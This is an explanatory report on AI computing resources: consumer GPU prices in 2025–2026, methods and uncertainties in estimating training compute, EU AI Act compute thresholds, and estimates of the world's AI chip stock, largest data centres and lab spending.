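Price changes are clearest for gaming cards because the same models stayed on sale throughout the year. TechSpot looks for the cheapest new card in stock in each of ten countries. The table gives its American prices for November 2025 and August 2026 (the latter from TechSpot, 2026), along with the newest available price for three of the cards.

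| Card | Memory (GB) | November 2025 | August 2026 | October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | 8 | $250 | $300 | $420 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 | $340 | $500 | – |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 | $400 | $730 | – |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | 16 | $580 | $750 | – |
| RTX 5080 | 16 | $980 | $1,550 | $2,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | $2,500 | $4,900 | $6,599 |

The newest prices come from TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) for the RTX 5050, Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) for the RTX 5080, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* for the RTX 5090. Each card's price rose while its specifications stayed the same, so its speed, memory and bandwidth per dollar all fell by the same proportion. Over a year, they fell by 40% for the RTX 5050, about half for the RTX 5080 and more than 60% for the RTX 5090.

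The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti use the same processor but differ by 8 GB of memory, so comparing their prices shows how much of the increase comes from memory. The extra 8 GB cost $60 in November 2025 and $230 in August 2026. That nearly fourfold rise is close to the rise in the price of memory itself.

A buyer can avoid part of the loss by switching models. Tom's Hardware's *$1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025* (2026) reports that within about four months the same sum bought only an RTX 5070 Ti, the next card down. By August 2026 that card cost $1,050. The RX 9070 XT still offered 16 GB of memory for $750, but its bandwidth was 640 GB per second, compared with 960 for the RTX 5080. In November 2025, $400 could buy either of two cards with 16 GB. In August it could buy at most 12 GB, on Intel's Arc B580.

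These are American prices, and some rose less elsewhere. TechSpot calls the RTX 5050's jump in the United States an outlier, but card prices across all ten countries still rose by 35% in three months. The figures leave out second-hand cards.

There is less evidence on phones. In February IDC gave a hypothetical example of what makers were likely to do, in which a phone with 12 GB of memory was followed by one with 8 GB at the same price. Counterpoint confirmed in November that makers were cutting memory, but did not say by how much. Buyers of cheap phones are therefore probably getting less capacity for local AI, but how much less is unknown.

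Expensive phones are an exception. The iPhone 18 Pro costs 9% more than the iPhone 17 Pro did at launch, but each dollar buys about 1.8 times as much Neural Engine speed and nearly 1.4 times as much bandwidth. If the new phone has 12 GB of memory, like the old one, memory per dollar fell by about 8%.

For small desktops, the nearest comparison is between the M6 Mac mini and the M4 model released two years earlier, in 2024. The M6 offers about 6% less bandwidth per dollar, and roughly a third more Neural Engine speed. Low-priced PCs with a fair amount of memory were still on sale in late 2026. Gangwar cites IDC on holiday offers of laptops with 16 GB for under $500, which IDC thought might be the last for some time.

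### A gaming card and a data-centre chip of the same year

NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 and the GB300 data-centre chip in 2025, both in its Blackwell generation. The comparison below uses peak 8-bit speeds, excluding any gain from skipping zeros, and an estimated 2025 price of $42,000 for the GB300.

| Per $1,000 | RTX 5090 at launch price | RTX 5090 at November 2026 price | GB300 at 2025 price |
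|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 419 | 127 | 119 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Bandwidth (GB/s) | 896 | 272 | 190 |

At its launch price, the gaming card offered 3.5 times the speed and more than twice the memory per dollar of the GB300. By November 2026 its advantage in speed per dollar had almost vanished, and it offered less memory per dollar than the GB300. The GB300 may also have risen in price since 2025, in which case the table understates the gaming card's relative value. The table overstates that value for work that needs 32-bit running totals, which halve the card's 8-bit speed but not the GB300's.

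Data centres had reasons to pay more for a GB300 even at the 2025 prices. It has 288 GB of memory, as much as nine RTX 5090s. Nine of those cards would have cost about $18,000 at launch, but at full load they draw 5,175 watts, compared with 1,400 for the GB300. They also need more servers, space and cooling.

A model spread over nine cards has to pass intermediate results between them for every token. The RTX 5090 lacks NVIDIA's fast link between chips and uses PCI Express instead, which carries up to 128 GB per second in both directions combined. A GB300 exchanges data at 1,800 GB per second with the other 71 chips in its cabinet. Link speed makes no difference for a model that fits on one card, which is why a gaming card can be good value at home but poor value for serving or training a very large model.

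NVIDIA also restricts the cheaper cards by contract. The licence for its GeForce software, which the gaming cards need to work, forbids use in data centres except for blockchain processing. A cloud company that wanted to rent out thousands of RTX 5090s would therefore need NVIDIA's permission. NVIDIA sells workstation cards without this restriction. One of them, the RTX Pro 4500, has a slower processor than the RTX 5090 but the same 32 GB of memory, and in July 2026 it cost about $3,100, nearly $900 less.

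## Estimates of the computation used to train AI models

Researchers estimate how much arithmetic went into training a model in two main ways, either by counting the operations that training requires or by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they spent training. Meta has published enough information to try both methods on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download and run).

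### Two calculations for Llama 3.1 405B

Running one token through a model takes about two FLOP per parameter, in training as in inference. Training adds a backward pass, which works back from the model's error to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because at each layer the computer has to work out how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's input. That makes six FLOP per parameter for each token:

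training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is also the figure Meta states for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

The multiplier of six is an approximation that leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. NVIDIA puts the computation for this model at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula gives, which would raise the total to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that the multiplier usually falls between 5 and 8. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula counts only the active parameters.

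The second method uses chips × time × peak speed × utilisation. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page with Meta's data on the whole model family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. That is about 78 days on 16,384 chips, the most Meta used at once. Each chip averaged 380 to 430 teraFLOP/s, or 38% to 43% of its 16-bit peak. Taking 400 teraFLOP/s,

(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (400 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

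The chips did not spend all of that time on useful training. In one 54-day period Meta recorded 466 interruptions, mostly because of faulty hardware, though it kept effective training time above 90%. At 90%, the total falls to 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so both methods give about the same total.

This agreement is a weaker check than it seems, because engineers normally measure utilisation by counting the model's operations and dividing by the time taken, so both calculations use the same count. The comparison mainly confirms that Meta's figures for tokens, chip-hours and speed are consistent with each other.

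For most other models, nobody outside the company knows the utilisation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where possible, but its methods document, *Estimation*, gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation for large runs. A wrong guess can change the estimate considerably. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model, based on utilisation that its developers measured while training the smaller one. Assuming 30% would have given less than half that figure, because the measured values imply about 65%.

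### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or training tokens for their leading models, so estimates for them rely on weaker clues.

Some estimates start from a remark about cost. Dividing the cost of a run by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the second formula converts into FLOP. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used this to estimate that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

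Researchers can also estimate training computation from the size of the cluster the company probably used. Epoch based its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 on secondhand reports of the number of chips and the length of the training run.

If even that is missing, Epoch can estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute and finds the compute that would produce the closed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

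Estimates of training computation based on benchmark scores become less accurate as methods improve, because a newer model can reach the same score with less computation. They also fail for reasoning models, which raise their scores by using more computation when they answer. Both problems make the estimates too high, but the one for GPT-4.5 may be too low. Its scores imply 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet elsewhere on the same list Epoch groups it by scale with Grok-3, for which it estimates seven times as much.

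Estimates of training computation derived from benchmark scores also cannot be used to study how much those scores improve with more computation, because the reasoning would be circular. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from such studies.

Epoch labels its records by how far off they might be. "Confident" records should be within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10, and "speculative" ones within about 31. Epoch intends these ranges to contain the true value 90% of the time. It uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record, which, taken literally, means its training compute could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute estimate may be more accurate than that, because the label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and training data.

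### From AlexNet to the models of 2026

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Over that period, the training compute of the five largest models at any given time rose about 10,000-fold.

The table lists estimates for some landmark models. The figures for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives rough values for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of neural-network research, and for the leading models of 2026. *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives figures for open-weight models, including the mixture-of-experts model Trinity Large.

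| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Basis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 10¹⁷ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | Order of magnitude only |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | Published parameters and tokens; high |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | Published parameters and tokens; high |
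| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | Secondhand reports of chips and time; low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Developer's own figure; high |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | Company statements on chips and time; fairly high |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | Outside estimate; moderate |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 2026 | 4.6 × 10²³ | *Thomson* | Developer's own estimate; fairly high |
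| Trinity Large | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | *ÜberWeb* | Active parameters and tokens; high |
| Leading models of 2026 | 2026 | about 3 × 10²⁶ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | Rough assumption; low |

The last figure is probably too low, since it is below Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. In September 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, more likely because companies disclose so little than because growth has stopped.

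The size of the largest data centres sets a rough upper limit on the computation used in a training run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. A 90-day run on the whole site, at 40% of peak speed, would use 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit numbers, or twice that in 8-bit numbers. A company would rarely give so large a site to a single run, so the biggest runs of 2026 probably used about 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is speculative and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

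Training compute rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2x a year over a little more than five years. This is below Epoch AI's 5x trend because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, and Epoch AI fits the trend to the five largest models at each date rather than to two models. Growth is also slower in other selections of models. Epoch AI reports 4.4x a year for AI models of all kinds since 2010. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* fits a line through twelve models from AlexNet onwards and gets 3.5x, although its first and last values alone imply almost 5x.

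Individual companies do not follow the trend smoothly. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5 in 2025. Another hundredfold increase would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, but OpenAI chose a smaller model.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

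Training compute can grow because developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI measured each factor for the largest models since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x |
| The three multiplied together | 3.6x | – |
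| Training compute, measured directly | 4.2x | 3.7x–4.6x |

The product is lower than the direct measurement because Epoch does not have all three figures for every model, so each row covers a slightly different set of models. Among models with complete data, the combined factors grew 4.3x a year, which agrees well with the 4.2x. Utilisation may have added a little, since it rose about 1.1x a year among the 22 models for which Epoch had estimates, but Epoch left it out because 22 models were too few.

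Using more chips accounts for about two fifths of the growth in training computation, longer training runs for a third, and faster chips for about a quarter. For the five largest models at each date, the number of chips accounted for more of the growth.

The trend since 2020 is steeper, at 5x a year, although Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier language-model runs grew somewhat more slowly in that period, by 1.4x a year. More and faster chips must then account for the other 3.6x. If chips became 1.41x as fast each year, as in the table, the number of chips per run grew about 2.5x a year. On these assumptions, the 10,000-fold rise came from roughly a 7-fold increase in run length, a 7-fold increase in chip speed and a 200-fold increase in the number of chips. These figures are approximate because the growth in chip speed comes from a different set of models, but most of the increase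 very likely came from buying more hardware. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a company that trains for too long would do better to wait for newer chips and methods.

### What training costs

Epoch estimates on its dashboard that training costs grow 3.5x a year. This fits the other trends. If compute grows 5x a year and performance per dollar grows 1.35x to 1.49x, spending must grow 3.4x to 3.7x a year.

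An older Epoch study, whose abstract appears on Longterm Wiki, found slower growth in training costs, at 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. It covers only the final training run, counting the cost of electricity and of the share of the chips' working life that the run used up. Over five years, costs would rise 80-fold at 2.4x a year and more than 500-fold at 3.5x. The higher rate is probably the better guide to recent language models, because the older study starts earlier, when training compute was growing more slowly.

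According to the same study, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, hardware for 47% to 67%, and energy for 2% to 6%. These costs include the computing used for experiments.

A company's computing budget is much bigger than the cost of any single training run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. This spending also covers research and answering users' questions, so its growth rate doesn't measure how fast training runs are growing.

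### What the totals leave out

A published training figure usually covers only the run that produced the finished model. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, excludes the smaller runs it used to choose the model's size. The largest of these took 10²² FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the main run, but a company may do many experiments and abandon some large runs. Outsiders rarely learn how much computation the experiments and abandoned runs used.

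The computation used after pretraining is harder to estimate. Meta had Llama 3 write between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, then trained the model on the best one. With ten answers of equal length, writing them takes 20 FLOP per parameter for each token in the chosen answer, and training on that answer takes another 6. The total of 26 is more than four times the 6 that the usual formula gives. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, also needs many attempts. The undercount hardly mattered when these later stages were short, but it can be a large part of the total for a reasoning model that had a long one.

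Estimates from chip time, by contrast, can be too high. Chips often run far below their peak speed while they generate answers, so assuming the 30% to 50% of peak that is normal in pretraining would overstate the computation done.

Researchers and regulators also draw the boundary in different places. Epoch includes the pretraining of any base model that a developer builds on, but records later finetuning separately. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what counts under the EU's AI Act:

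| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and finetuning | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), including discarded examples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of any existing parameters built into the model | Training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
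| | Training of separate models that grade answers |
| | Safety tests and other evaluations |

Under the rule on parent models, a small model's total can leave out much of the computation behind it. A developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, train a small one on the large model's answers, and not count the 10²⁶ FLOP toward the small model's total.

Neither Epoch nor the Commission adjusts its count of operations for number format. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double the recorded FLOP per hour on the same chips. Some of the recorded growth in training compute may therefore come from developers switching to shorter number formats.

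### Models above the EU's threshold

Lawmakers have begun to use these estimates to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, address its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission asks developers for an estimate they believe is accurate to within 30%, which is far more precise than outsiders' estimates usually are.

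Epoch AI's last full count, which runs to mid-2025, found 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that might be above it. Epoch rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gave no number for eight of the models. Six estimates were close to the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. One of these was for Inflection-2.5, whose developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute. Epoch raised the figure to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

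The current number is certainly higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

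Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. These totals depend partly on how Epoch defines a separate model. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

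More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also considers a threshold set relative to the largest training run to date. Its median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would be within a factor of ten of that run's compute, with little change from year to year.

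## Sales records and site surveys of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI publishes the most complete public estimates of the world's stock of AI chips. It uses company accounts to estimate how many chips have been sold, and satellite images and permits to estimate how many are installed at large sites. Its estimates of who owns and uses the chips are based partly on the sales estimates, so an error in the sales estimates affects those too.

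### From company accounts to chips

Epoch tracks chips designed by NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a different method for each company, depending on what it discloses.

Epoch estimates NVIDIA's and AMD's chip sales by dividing revenue by price. AMD reported $3.55 billion of data-centre revenue for the third quarter of 2024, but that included ordinary server processors. Epoch used AMD's statements about other periods to attribute 42% of it, about $1.5 billion, to AI chips. It then split that sum among AMD's models and divided each model's share by an estimated price. For the main model, the MI300X, a price of $12,500 gives about 94,000 units, with a 90% interval of 75,000 to 119,000. Epoch's figures for NVIDIA are more certain because NVIDIA has disclosed total shipments of its two latest generations on the market,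 Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell.

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from the factory. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips and networking equipment together, and its executives have said that custom AI chips account for 65% to 70% of the total. Epoch estimates Google's part of the custom-chip revenue, then works out a price per chip from the cost of the components and Broadcom's profit margin.

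Amazon uses its Trainium chips in its own data centres, so there are no chip sales on which to base an estimate. Epoch estimated that two campuses serving Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, assumed that this was about half of the total, and so estimated a total of 2.5 million by the end of 2025. Amazon has since disclosed that it had deployed only 1.4 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Some of the difference may be chips awaiting installation, but the estimate was probably too high. A Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, so the error is at most about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of the world total.

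Epoch relies on outside estimates for Huawei. For 2025, these range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch uses the higher figure, which it converts to 530,000 H100-equivalents.

### The world total and its growth

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because a designer may book a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before a cloud company has installed the servers. If the delay was one quarter, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and if it was two quarters, about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. These installation times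 favour the higher figure, although they exclude any time the chips spent at the server manufacturer.

Epoch's later growth figures imply that total sales reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Designers sold about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew at 2.5x a year, the next three quarters added 19 million, bringing the total to 39 million. Applying Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth in a year to the 16 million sold by September 2025 gives 42 million. If chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold, 25 to 31 million would have been running by the end of September 2026. At the same rate of growth, total sales would reach nearly 50 million by the end of 2026.

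Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Its earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated 3.3x a year, but that was growth in the total stock since 2022, so it included the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The quarterly figures behind that estimate add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a nearly sixfold rise that has not happened again.

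Gaps in the early records also made growth look faster. The data start in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The count therefore starts from almost nothing, although many older chips were already in use. In the first quarter of 2024, the three newly added companies made up 25% of recorded sales. Total recorded sales rose 73% from the previous quarter, but sales by NVIDIA and Google alone rose only 30%.

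The newer rate is therefore a better guide to the present. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock ends up growing at the same rate. The two rates are already close, as the stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in Li's more recent figure. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Google's purchases, by contrast, were accelerating. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power shipped the quarter before.

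### How much power the chips use

Epoch AI's first published total was over 15 million H100-equivalents. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, it calculates that those chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because of the other server parts, the network and the cooling. The same chips would therefore need some 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The stock has more than doubled since that first total.

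### Measuring a site from outside

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, which together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The images show how far construction has progressed and how much cooling equipment each site has. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling gives an estimate of the site's power. Permits can add details about power equipment such as backup generators and substations.

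Turning power into computing power requires knowing which chips are inside. The table uses Epoch's figures for the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network but not of the cooling:

| Chip | Power per chip (watts) | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 690 |
| Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 750 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210 |

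A site full of GB200s has about 1.75 times the computing power of one running H100s on the same amount of electricity. Mistaking one chip for another could cause a larger error than misjudging the site's power supply.

Timing is another source of error. In January 2026 Epoch expected Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, to have a million Trainium2 chips running within days, which agreed with Amazon's statement. Epoch later estimated that about 700,000 were running at the end of 2025, and its survey gives March 2026 as the month the site reaches roughly a million.

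### The largest data centres

The record for the largest site has changed hands often since 2024. These are some of the record holders in Epoch AI's survey, with its newer figure for Colossus 2 and two planned sites:

| Date | Site | Main users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI; later Anthropic | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 300,000 |
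| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,500,000 |
| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2,000,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion | Meta | 3,700,000 |

SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, and Cursor makes AI software for programmers.

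Since August 2024, the record for computing power has doubled every seven months (about 3.3x a year), and the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months (about 2.3x a year). The difference comes from better chips and implies that record sites get about 43% more computing per watt each year.

Known plans imply slower growth, from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, which would be a doubling roughly every 11 months. But the plans can change, and the survey covers less than half of the world's computing power. In June 2026, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach only 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, well below its size by November.

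Epoch estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build. Colossus 2 was a little faster. Epoch's first entry for it, from February 2025, lists no computing power. The site had 280,000 H100-equivalents by October 2025, 560,000 by April 2026 and 1.5 million by November. The November total would need about 1.2 gigawatts if all the chips were GB200s. Developers open buildings one at a time, so a site can start work long before it is complete. Hyperion is slower. It was in the survey by December 2024, but Epoch expected it to have no computing power before December 2026.

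### Shares by company and country

The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are often called "hyperscalers" because they run some of the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. Chips designed by NVIDIA provided about 13 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents.

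Epoch works out each country's share from customs records and estimates of the chips China makes itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

By Epoch's ownership count, which leaves out smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate gives 1.7 million, or about 8% of the world total. Smuggling therefore probably explains much of the difference between the two shares.

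Customs records show only some of this trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

Site surveys are even less complete for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its infrastructure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that one visible site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 105,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, or 7% as much as Colossus 2.

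Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and neither the ownership count nor the customs records would assign these to China. The share of the world's AI computing power that Chinese companies can use is therefore probably higher than the share of the world's AI chips located in China.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so they hardly appear in ownership figures. SpaceXAI has its own data centres, but it has rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

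OpenAI has disclosed the most, reporting data-centre capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert this power into computing capacity, Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix NVIDIA was selling, after a short delay. It estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years. Power grew only about tenfold because the newer chips do more computing per watt.

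The estimate depends on what OpenAI's gigawatt figures include. Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that they cover only servers and network equipment. If they also include cooling, the estimate for 2025 falls to just over 1 million H100-equivalents. As a separate check, OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing can be divided by the going rental price. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate. For 2024 it gives 506,000, almost a third more than the power-based estimate.

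Estimates for the other developers are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
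| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million chips. That is 38% of the world's running chips if installation takes one quarter, which leaves 16 million running, but 51% if it takes two quarters, which leaves 12 million. Epoch's earlier conclusion that the five probably used less than half holds with the shorter delay but becomes doubtful with the longer one.

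The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use AI chips for a lot of other work. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs some of DeepMind's models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. By outside estimates, this took up about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, before the company shifted its priorities towards frontier models.

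The figure for Anthropic comes mainly from an investor memo by OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic rented cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch also counts the computing that cloud companies use to sell access to Anthropic's models, but it leaves out the equivalent for OpenAI because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't pay for that computing. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

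The remaining chips go to smaller AI developers, companies that run open-weight models, and work such as recommendation systems, image generation, biology and robotics. Growth in the world's stock of chips therefore does not necessarily mean larger frontier training runs. Even OpenAI used only about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to answer users.

### What the laboratories spend

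The spending data are more recent than the estimates of chips in use, which stop at the end of 2025. The table combines reported cloud costs for 2024 and 2025 with Epoch's figures for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, so the definitions may not match exactly.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
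| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | about $50 billion planned for the year |

Anthropic reportedly spent only about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but it spent more in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Its annual rate of nearly $40 billion was approaching OpenAI's planned budget. This is consistent with their long-run growth, which has been about 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

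Some of the increase in 2026 came from higher prices rather than more chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of the year and May. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly well above the usual rate.

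## Experiments on what more computation buys

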